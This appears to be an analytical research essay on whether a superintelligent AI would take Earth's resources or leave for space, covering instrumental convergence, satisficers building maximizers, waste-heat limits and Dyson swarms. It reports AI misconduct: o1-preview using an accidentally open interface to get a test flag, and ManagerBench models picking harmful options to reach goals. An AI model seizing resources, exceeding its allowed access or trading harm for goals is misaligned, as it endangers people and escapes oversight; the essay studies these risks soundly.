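Suppose an AI's only goal is for one archive to survive for a million years. Survival is worth 1 and loss is worth 0, so the goal has a strict cap. The AI can store copies in different places, and each copy independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being destroyed. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 10⁻ⁿ. Three copies give 99.9 percent and six give 99.9999 percent, but no number of copies gives 100 percent. Under uncertainty, the expected value of this capped goal therefore approaches its ceiling quickly but never reaches it.

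A chess engine has a capped goal, because a win is worth one point however many pieces the winner has left. In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky points out that the engine Stockfish still fights for every pawn, because pawns help it win. He adds that someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once it is sure of winning, but that this version would be no simpler to build.

The archive's guardian would not necessarily dismantle Earth. Its copies would be safest far apart, so it would have good reason to send some to other stars and little reason to put many on one planet. Taking Earth might also involve a fight that put the archive at risk. Earth would matter to an AI like this mostly because humans might switch it off or build a competitor. This concern could be just as bad for humans as a desire for Earth's metal, but a large supply of metal elsewhere would not remove it.

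A small penalty on effort would also stop the guardian quickly. If the penalty for each copy were one millionth of the value of success, the guardian would make six copies and stop, because a seventh would raise the chance of success by only 0.9 millionths. Bounded behavior is therefore easy to specify, but it is harder to tell whether training would produce it and whether it would last.

### Would an unambitious AI stay unambitious?

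A maximizer seeks the best outcome it can get, while a satisficer stops at one that is good enough. Whether an agent is a maximizer or a satisficer is separate from the shape of its goal. A maximizer with the archive goal would keep adding copies as long as they helped, whereas a satisficer content with a 99.9 percent chance of success would stop at three.

Yudkowsky doubts that satisficing would last in an AI that can build other AIs or rewrite itself, because building a maximizer is also a good enough plan. He compares a satisficer to a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies as servants, which might be the laziest thing to do. Similarly, the archive's guardian could meet its standard by storing three copies itself or by writing a program that protects the archive by every available means.

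This argument shows that a satisficer *may* build a maximizer. To show that it *will*, Yudkowsky needs a reason for it to choose that plan over the many others that are good enough. Laziness could be such a reason if the AI counts only its own effort, since writing one program might be less work than storing three copies. But an AI that also counted the effort of everything it built would count building a maximizer as a huge amount of work. A satisficer would also have to make sure that the maximizer shared its goal, which is the alignment problem that its own makers faced.

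The argument is stronger if a satisficer modifies itself many times. Suppose each modification has a 1 percent chance of turning it into a maximizer, and maximizers never change back. The chance that it is still a satisficer is about 37 percent after 100 modifications (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1 percent after 500. Satisficing would then need active protection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, nobody could rely on a satisficer to provide that protection, though a maximizer might not preserve its own goal either.

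Even if a satisficer built a maximizer, the result would depend on the goal it passed on. A maximizer with the archive goal would keep seeking more certainty, with rapidly diminishing returns, and would still have little use for Earth's metal. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most worrying when a satisficer's underlying goal is unbounded, such as when it would like as many paperclips as possible but settles for a million.

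Yudkowsky's other technical argument is that training might give an AI a messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one of which would probably be unbounded. He thinks a part covering the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. He argues that one unbounded part is enough for the AI to keep gaining from more resources. If *V* is the sum of 99 capped parts and one linear part, each further unit of energy still increases *V* through the linear part after the AI has satisfied the capped ones.

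The arithmetic supports him if the parts are independent and add together. If each of a hundred parts had a 1 percent chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one would be is 63 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be under 10 percent. But the same training process would produce all the parts, so they might well be all bounded or all unbounded.

The parts of an AI's goal might not add together, either. They might work like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are no use to someone who has only one right shoe. An unbounded part would then be worth pursuing only as far as the bounded parts allowed. A goal with more parts is also more likely to include one that favors leaving humans alone, and even a slight preference of that kind could outweigh a weak unbounded part.

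Both technical arguments establish a danger, but they aren't strong enough to support a prediction. Yudkowsky himself treats them as secondary to simpler arguments, including that developers would replace an AI that did too little. He also warns that the existence of unambitious people is not reassuring evidence, because those people have never been offered the universe.

### The instrumental case for resources

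Both sides of the debate expect a superintelligence to seek resources whatever its final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces this idea mainly to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. They reasoned the same way about other instrumental goals. An AI can do little for its final goal once switched off, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has reasons to protect that goal from change and to improve its own thinking. Bostrom held that these instrumental goals help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

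In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Such an AI would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources", which include the matter in human bodies. The example works partly because the digits of pi never end. An AI that wanted only the first trillion digits could calculate them on a modest computer, and it could use more resources only to finish sooner or to check its answer.

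In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

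Gallow then tests the claim with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He gives every way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia desires it. The draw favors no outcome, and each number is independent of the others. For any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. A plan that ends with Sia holding both Earth and space therefore has no advantage over a plan that leaves Earth alone.

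He does find that when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices, it tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, to keep its desires as they are, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favorite, so Sia has a nine in ten chance of waiting on the first day. But having more choices later is different from having more resources, or even from staying alive. For example, Sia is biased toward playing Russian roulette if the safe option ends the game and each round of roulette leads to another choice.

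Gallow's result depends heavily on how he draws Sia's desires. He draws the value she places on each outcome independently, so she is as likely to prefer a thousand paperclips to a thousand and one as the reverse. But people build AI systems to produce more profit, more accurate predictions or more cures, and extra resources usually do help with goals like these. Gallow shows that total ignorance about an AI's goal isn't a good reason to expect it to seek resources, but his result doesn't rule out that training will tend to produce goals for which resources are useful.

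Tarsney's conclusion is more mixed. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including those it can only make more or less probable. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position improves on the weaker one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might provide such an improvement, though Tarsney cautions that the comparison is quite idealized.

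Often, however, neither position includes the other. A simple example has four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The power to exclude lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The power to promote lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An AI that is content with every outcome but one would rather exclude, since this makes a good result certain, while promoting gives it only a 5/6 chance. An AI that likes only one outcome would rather promote, since this gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting which power an AI would choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals. AIs with bounded goals will often be content with most outcomes, and will care more about preventing a few bad ones than about getting more of anything.

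Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most maximizers. He makes exceptions for agents that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it and for agents whose prospects are already very good without it. An AI that held the rest of the solar system would fit the second exception if the value it got from resources quickly approached a ceiling, but not if that value kept rising in proportion to its resources, because it would always have more to gain.

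An AI could control Earth without using it up. If it controlled both Earth and space, it could do anything that an AI with space alone could do, because it could choose to leave Earth as it was. Tarsney's results therefore give more support to the claim that an AI would want control of Earth than to the claim that it would mine the planet or block its sunlight. To support the second claim, one must also show that using Earth would serve the AI's goal better than leaving it alone.

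Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power is useful for most goals, that agents tend to pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

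He then examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns how many ways of assigning values to outcomes would favor each choice. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can pick any of three. If we shuffle four different values among the four outcomes, the highest value goes to an outcome in the room three times out of four, so most assignments favor entering the room. The theorem generalizes this result, and Turner's team conjectured that agents that choose the outcome they value most would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

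Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is very different from seizing the world's resources. He also tests the theorem by replacing the shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there. If they would, developers would have an easy way to keep them harmless. But if a clever agent would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents do.

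His last objection is that we can learn little from shuffled values about the values an agent actually has. Someone could value robbing an old lady above helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean most people only narrowly escaped having such values. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges a different part of Bostrom's argument, the idea of "promoting" a goal, and argues that existing accounts of it do not support the dangerous conclusion.

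These criticisms weaken the claim that almost any superintelligence would take Earth, though scruples like Thorstad's would not restrain an indifferent one.

### Goals about how things are done

The four value functions rank an AI's possible futures only by how much the AI ends up with, but an agent can also care about how it gets there, as in Thorstad's bank example. A keen chess player, for instance, wants to win without cheating. An AI with an unbounded goal could similarly want to make as many paperclips as it can without taking anything already in use. It would expand through space indefinitely and still leave Earth alone.

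An AI might prefer some means to others for reasons that aren't moral. Gallow points out that an AI calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to use humanity's atoms for something else. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse power even when it would help. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Power-seeking would then still be more likely than not, because power is useful.

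However, people do know something about the AIs they train, and they deliberately train them to follow rules about how they pursue their goals. How much this would protect Earth depends on exactly what the AI learned. An AI that would never attack a human might still put up so many solar collectors that Earth froze. One that refused to take human property itself might build another machine without that rule, much as Yudkowsky's satisficer might build a maximizer.

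Thorstad is fairly optimistic that advanced AIs would learn suitable limits, because language models already understand moral ideas well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But *ManagerBench* (2025) found that when language models had to choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm, many chose harmful options to achieve the goal, even though they broadly agreed with human judges about which option was more harmful.

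### Experiments on bounded goals

In 2024, Yudkowsky illustrated his argument about ambition with an episode OpenAI reported from its tests of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In a hacking exercise, the model had to break into a program and find hidden text called a flag. The program failed to start because of a fault in the testing system. The model looked around the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag.

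Yudkowsky took this as evidence that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to "go hard". The behavior is good evidence of persistence, but it does not show that the model had an unbounded goal. There was only one flag to find, and an AI can be extremely determined in pursuing a goal that it can finish.

A more direct test is whether an AI stays within a limit in its instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave simple tasks to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small language models from 2024. Each model did ten 100-step trials of each task and received a written score after every step. In one task, both models mostly succeeded in keeping a single quantity near a target while it drifted at random.

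When the models had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100, they often did well for a while and then drove one quantity far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 above the target, even though overshooting lowered its score.

In a different task, the models divided ten units at each step between two objectives with diminishing returns, so the best approach was to keep the two balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into one objective from step 11 to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that an explicit hint about balance improved performance considerably but did not prevent every failure. Even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

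Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing during long tasks or, less dramatically, that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. The 11,000 trial fits the second explanation well, because for long stretches GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 each time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. The models did not always drift toward taking more. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took less than it could have.

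The published tables show selected trials and give no failure rates, so they don't show how often any of this happened. The experiments do show that an AI instructed to stay within a limit won't necessarily do so over a long run. They provide very little evidence about a superintelligence, however. These models made mistakes at tasks they seemed to understand, and a far more capable AI would presumably not overshoot a target by accident. The risk with a superintelligence is that its real goal might have no upper limit, and testing how well a small model follows a prompt can't show whether that is true.

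In later experiments, some models did too much and some stopped too soon. *SimulCost* (2026) asked language models to choose settings for physics simulations that would give accurate results with little computation. Experts who read the records found cases in which a model already had a good enough result but kept looking for the best one, although its instructions said that every attempt added to the total computation. In other cases, models accepted the first result that seemed stable and missed solutions that needed less computation.

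*Compiled Agency* (2026) studied when coding agents stop improving programs that play computer games, such as StarCraft II. In 91 percent of sessions with a simple dungeon game, the agents stopped even though their results had never leveled off. The best predictor of stopping was how much text the session had used. Each model had a typical amount, though nobody had given it a limit. In seven of nine models, the last test was usually a needless repeat of an earlier one on an unchanged program. A tenth model, Astra, solved its task quickly, confirmed the result and stopped, and it never stopped after a failed test.

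Current agents can stop even when more work would help, which counts against the idea that every capable AI pursues its task without limit. But their habit of stopping after a certain amount of text is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do with a planet. Like Yudkowsky's unambitious people, these agents had very little to gain by continuing.

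## Why Earth's resources would be used first, and for how long

An AI drawn to space would still start on Earth, because its computers are here, along with nearly every mine, power station and factory. Even if it eventually moved most of its industry off the planet, people would have to live through the years before it did. The danger to them would depend on how long that took and how large industry on Earth grew in the meantime.

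### What the first factory in space would need

A self-sustaining factory in space would have to dig up rock, refine it, shape the metal into parts, and make its own solar panels, chips and robots. Nobody has built one. Until somebody does, every machine in space will depend on mines, chip plants, power stations and rockets on Earth.

The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used them to study an economy in which AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work. Such an economy can drop most consumer goods, but it still needs steel, machine tools, electronics, construction and a lot of electricity. A factory in space would have to reproduce those supply chains or keep importing what it couldn't make.

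Importing parts from Earth might work well for a while, because the hardest parts to make tend to be light. Suppose an industry in space makes 99 percent of its mass from local rock and imports the rest, mostly chips. To grow to a million tonnes, it would need 10,000 tonnes from Earth. SpaceX has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported by Fortune (2026). So an AI could start building in space long before it could make chips there. But it would then have a strong reason to keep the chip plants on Earth running, and to expand them as its industry in space grew.

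Chip plants may also limit how fast everything else can grow. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a LessWrong post that does a more detailed version of Binder's calculation, argued that chipmaking is so complex, and new plants so slow to build, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. The post's author replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more plants early.

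### How fast industry could double

People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. Robots would remove that obstacle, since factories could make workers too. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time from one year to nearly two.

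Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and makes too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* notes similar speeds in other estimates that assume full automation, including those in a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and 2025 work by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research nonprofit Forethought.

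Better technology could make growth much faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* examines how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. Today's panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. An economy that prioritized fast growth could use very thin panels designed to last one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines included, such a system would produce the energy needed to build another in about ten days. After adding the energy used to build the factories, and delays in building and transport, the post estimates that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This limit accounts only for energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and, according to the post, might well be slower.

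Current growth in robot production gives little guidance to future growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025, and a shortage of precision gears would currently limit production to around 500,000 a year.

A doubling time of one month is therefore close to the fastest that anyone has defended with detailed engineering, and one year is a typical estimate for full automation. Five years would represent an expansion slowed by regulation or bottlenecks, though this is still far faster than the present rate, at which world energy use doubles in about 34 years.

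Any of these rates gives industry on Earth a large advantage over industry in space. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Suppose an AI sets up a factory in space with 18 megawatts, a millionth as much, and both industries double every year. After nine years, Earth's industry would use about 500 times as much power as now, while the space factory would use 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. To catch up in that time, the space factory would have to double every four months or receive a lot of equipment from Earth.

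### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The waste-heat limit is the level of power use at which this heat makes the surface too hot.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming. If *x* is the waste heat divided by the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the average temperature rises by

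288 × ((1 + *x*)^¼ − 1) degrees Celsius,

where 288 is today's average surface temperature in kelvins. The power of one quarter is there because a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise in temperature gets rid of a lot of heat.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 6,700 times humanity's energy use. Waste heat today is therefore about 0.015 percent of absorbed sunlight, and it affects the climate far less than greenhouse gases do. Exponential growth in energy use would change this quickly. The time this takes is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, as with the two factory sites.

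| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming by the formula | Doublings from today | Doubling every month | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.7 °C | 6.1 | 6 months | 6 years | 30 years |
| 8.6 percent | 6 °C | 9.2 | 9 months | 9 years | 46 years |
| 18 percent | 12 °C | 10.2 | 10 months | 10 years | 51 years |
| 100 percent | 54 °C | 12.7 | 13 months | 13 years | 64 years |

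According to earlier research cited by Balbi and Lingam, rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and 12 °C could make large parts of the planet too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive.

In Binder's slower start, the first two doublings take six years in total. Energy use would reach the 6 °C level after about 13 years if each later doubling took one year, and after about 20 years if each took two.

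The formula probably understates the eventual warming, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge. It doesn't account for a warmer atmosphere holding more water vapor, which traps more heat. At some point this feedback becomes a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet cannot cool itself until its oceans have boiled away. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that this point ranges from 10 percent to more than 21 percent extra sunlight, depending on the climate model. If waste heat has the same effect as sunlight, Earth would reach that point after 9.4 to 10.5 doublings, well before the last row of the table.

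The formula, however, gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle, and the oceans warm slowly. If industry doubled every month, it could pass the size that would eventually cause 6 °C of warming before the air had warmed by anything like that much. This lag would delay the damage, but also let industry grow far beyond a safe size before the effects were obvious.

An AI could delay the waste-heat limit by using solar power, because a panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, so a perfectly black panel adds about 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it collects, which allows nearly two more doublings. But panels need land, and *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that covering all of Earth's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, which an economy run entirely on solar power would need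 after 8.4 doublings. The panels would therefore take people's farmland before waste heat became the main problem.

Solar panels would cover the last of the land quickly. If solar power doubled every year, panels would go from covering an eighth of the land to covering all of it in three years, with half of the land covered in the final year.

Mineral shortages would do little to push industry off Earth sooner. Binder finds that Earth has enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's, and since mining is only about 1 percent of output, even steep increases in its cost would barely slow growth. The solar design in *part 4* would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium at about 100 terawatts, but seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs could avoid cesium. Copper would start to run short only once panels covered most of the land.

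### Reasons to move early

The waste-heat limit is also the best reason to expect an AI to move into space. Machines there radiate their heat away from Earth, and they can add more radiators as they grow. Abbot and Malani point out that moving power generation or industry into space might avoid the problem even if people stayed on Earth.

An AI with large ambitions would eventually have to leave Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could increase it a billionfold beyond that. Those increases are about 12 and 30 doublings, respectively. If energy supply doubled every year, Earth could sustain about 12 years of growth. A superintelligence that planned ahead would start preparing to leave long before then.

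Leaving Earth takes little energy. A kilogram needs 63 million joules to escape the planet's gravity, which is about 17 kilowatt-hours, or less than $2 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If a launch system wasted nine-tenths of its energy, it would use 170 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about what an average American home uses in six days. At that efficiency, 1 percent of the world's present energy use could launch about 9 million tonnes a year. The difficulty is building the launchers, but robots could build many of them without labor costs.

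Gravity is far weaker at some possible destinations. Escaping the Moon takes about a twentieth as much energy as escaping Earth. Escaping an asteroid 10 kilometers across takes about 17 joules per kilogram, roughly the energy needed to lift a kilogram onto a high shelf on Earth. Moving material to another part of the solar system takes much more energy, because its orbit around the Sun also has to change. The weak gravity therefore helps most if the AI uses the material where it finds it.

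Space also has the advantages of constant sunlight and no weather. Good desert sites average about 270 watts of sunlight per square meter over day and night, somewhat more than Bardi's figure of 200. A panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun gets about five times as much and needs no protection from rain or hail. But sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. In the middle of the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, a panel would receive about 190 watts per square meter, roughly 30 percent less than in a good desert. To combine the belt's easy digging with stronger sunlight, an AI would have to move either the material or the power.

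Travel time is another drawback if industry grows quickly. The most fuel-efficient route to the asteroid belt takes about 15 months. If industry on Earth doubled every month, it would grow 30,000-fold before a factory launched today arrived, far exceeding the waste-heat limit. The Moon is only a few days away, and more powerful engines could shorten the longer trips. Even so, the faster an AI can grow, the more of its growth will happen near its starting point.

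### Signal delay

Distance also slows communication, and the delay matters more to a mind that thinks quickly. The table shows how long a signal's round trip at the speed of light would seem to an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, and to one that thinks a million times as fast.

| Distance | Round trip | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
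| Across a city (30 km) | 0.0002 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| To a satellite overhead (600 km) | 0.004 seconds | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
| To the other side of Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| To the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 1 month |
| To the asteroid belt at its closest | 28 minutes | 20 days | 54 years |

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of human minds copied into computers and running at high speed. He predicts that most of them would crowd into a few dense cities, partly so that they could talk to each other without noticeable delays. A superintelligence whose parts had to exchange data constantly would have the same reason to stay compact. As long as most of its hardware was on Earth, new hardware would be most useful nearby.

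Signal delay gives an AI a reason to keep its computers close together, wherever they are. It is a good reason to expect the main computing center to stay on or near Earth at first, but if the largest cluster were in orbit, delay would favor adding more computers there. Delay is only a weak reason to expect the AI to leave asteroids alone, because the AI could send a copy of itself to run a distant mine on the spot.

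### Where companies are putting AI computers

Companies are already choosing between Earth and orbit for their AI computing, and nearly all of it is on the ground, with only a handful of chips in orbit. Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, or roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts.

Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-center chips in November 2025. Google followed on October 1, 2026, with a satellite about the size of a refrigerator. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that it carries four of Google's own AI chips and will show how well they withstand radiation, launch stress and extreme temperatures. The experiments should last a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*. Google originally announced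 plans to launch two such prototypes by early 2027.

SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, for permission to operate up to a million orbiting data centers. SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star (quoted in FCC, 2026). The FCC granted the license on November 25 for a constellation called Starmind, and SpaceX says it could start launching AI satellites as early as 2028. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites on December 1.

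In *Starmind*, the satellite analyst Glenn Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet of computing satellites at most. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing, which has reached orbit only twice. SpaceX's license requires only one satellite by November 2033. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models. In the most favorable, computing in orbit was about 50 percent more expensive than computing on the ground, and in the least favorable it was over three times as expensive. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, but the launch target comes from SpaceX.

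If 100 gigawatts of computing took 3,000 launches, even 145 launches a year would carry almost 5 gigawatts, comparable to Forethought's estimate for all the AI in the world. The result depends heavily on whether Starship becomes reliable and cheap to fly. Launch prices are just as uncertain. Starcloud has used $30 per kilogram, while its chief executive cited $500 in March 2026.

These projects show that building on the ground is cheaper with today's rockets and factories, and that an AI taking over in the next few years would find almost all of its hardware on Earth. They are poor evidence about what a superintelligence would choose once it had robots to build its launchers. Companies also have reasons for going to orbit that an AI in control of the planet would not share, such as avoiding local opposition and long waits for a grid connection. None of the projects involves leaving Earth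 in the sense the departure argument requires. Starmind's satellites, for example, would orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometers up and use chips made on the ground.

### How much damage could come first

One argument that an AI would do little harm before it moved into space is that the move might take little industry. Suppose energy use on Earth doubles three times, to 144 terawatts, and the AI then puts all further growth into space. Waste heat would warm the planet by less than 0.1 °C. Solar panels supplying that energy would cover about 2.4 percent of the land, and the AI could put nearly all of them in deserts. At Binder's rates this stage would take seven or eight years, and most people could live through it if the AI did them no other harm.

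Burning fossil fuels would make the same period much worse. An AI that cared only about speed would have reason to burn them, because Binder's estimates imply that they allow almost twice the growth rate. People now emit about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that doubled every year, the total over six years would be about 3,400 billion tonnes, which contains almost as much carbon as all known reserves of coal, oil and gas. Climate scientists estimate that each thousand billion tonnes causes about 0.45 °C of warming, so those six years would add about 1.5 °C, more than people have caused since the Industrial Revolution. Waste heat would eventually add another 0.7 °C.

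The damage would be much greater if industry on Earth kept growing after the first factories opened in space. An indifferent AI would have no reason to stop that growth at a level that suited people. Computer chips commonly run at 60 to 80 °C, so a climate 12 °C warmer would make cooling somewhat harder for machines while making much of the planet deadly for humans. An AI would want to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect, which would threaten its equipment too, but it could use far more power than people could survive without causing one.

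The date of the first launch is therefore a poor guide to how people would fare. If energy use doubled every year, an AI that began moving industry into space after three years could leave the climate close to what it is now by not expanding its industry on Earth any further. If it instead let that industry keep doubling, it would reach the 6 °C level about six years later.

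## What industry in space would do to Earth's sunlight

An AI that moved every factory off Earth and wanted nothing there could still end most life on the planet by capturing the Sun's light before it arrived. Step 4 of the departure argument, that a superintelligence will leave humans alone, would then fail even though the AI had left.

### Building a Dyson swarm

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that capture its light. A solid shell would be unstable, as *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes, so builders would have to use a swarm of collectors, each in its own orbit. Nobody needs to plan the swarm as a whole. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright compares its growth to that of a forest whose canopy slowly closes and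 blocks the light.

An AI would probably build its swarm between Earth and the Sun, where sunlight is stronger. A collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,100 watts per square meter, nearly seven times what it would receive at Earth's distance. Wright finds that until a swarm catches most of a star's light, the best place for each collector is as close to the star as its machinery can withstand.

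The best-known design comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show how easily a civilization could spread to other galaxies, and they needed a power source for launching the probes. Their plan is to take Mercury apart. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's average distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square meters, and half of Mercury's mass would cover it at 3.9 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. They make these assumptions:

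- The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors in orbit send a third of the energy they receive back to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram.
- Half of the material becomes collectors, and processing it and moving it into position takes five years.

In a year, each square meter of collector would lift about 1,060 kilograms of rock and metal, enough for 136 square meters of new collector. The swarm's growth rate therefore depends mostly on the five-year wait, and the swarm would double in size about every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

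Heat could greatly slow this down. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that power sent to Mercury warms the planet, which can cool only by radiating. In the last months of the plan, Mercury would receive about 0.2 percent of the Sun's output. If all of that became heat, the surface would reach about 20,000 °C. The work would take about 850 years if the surface had to stay below 1,700 °C, a temperature at which much of the rock would already be melting. Machines that could survive 3,700 °C, close to the limit for any known solid, could finish in about 50 years.

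The essay also suggests getting around the problem by making the collectors lighter. If they weighed a hundredth as much, the AI would have to lift only 1 percent of Mercury, and the 850 years would shrink to about 14. Such a swarm would weigh less than the asteroid belt, so the AI might not need Mercury. The 31-year figure is best read as an illustration of what exponential growth can do once self-copying factories exist. The actual time could be much longer or somewhat shorter.

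### How fast the light would fade

The drop in Earth's sunlight would lag behind the drop in Mercury's mass, because each collector takes five years to reach its place. The last collectors would arrive in about year 36. The table assumes that the collectors spread out evenly, never shade each other, and keep doubling every eight months until they cover the whole sphere.

| Time | Direct sunlight that Earth has lost |
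|---|---|
| 10 years before completion (year 26) | 0.003 percent |
| 5 years before (year 31, when Mercury is gone) | 0.6 percent |
| 2 years before | 13 percent |
| 16 months before | 25 percent |
| 8 months before | 50 percent |
| Completion (year 36) | 100 percent |

For about the first 30 years, the swarm would dim Earth's sunlight by no more than about 0.1 percent, which is how much the Sun's own output varies over its 11-year cycle. Farmers would not notice the change, though astronomers would see Mercury shrinking. Earth would then lose most of its sunlight in under two years.

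A real swarm would probably let some sunlight through. Wright shows that if collectors orbit at random and sometimes shade one another, the share of light that gets through is *e*^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design *τ* is 1, so random orbits would let 37 percent of the sunlight through, which is plenty for most plants. Tripling the collector area would cut this to 5 percent. Wright finds that the most productive swarms have a total collector area a few times that of the sphere, and thinner collectors would make the extra area easy to supply.

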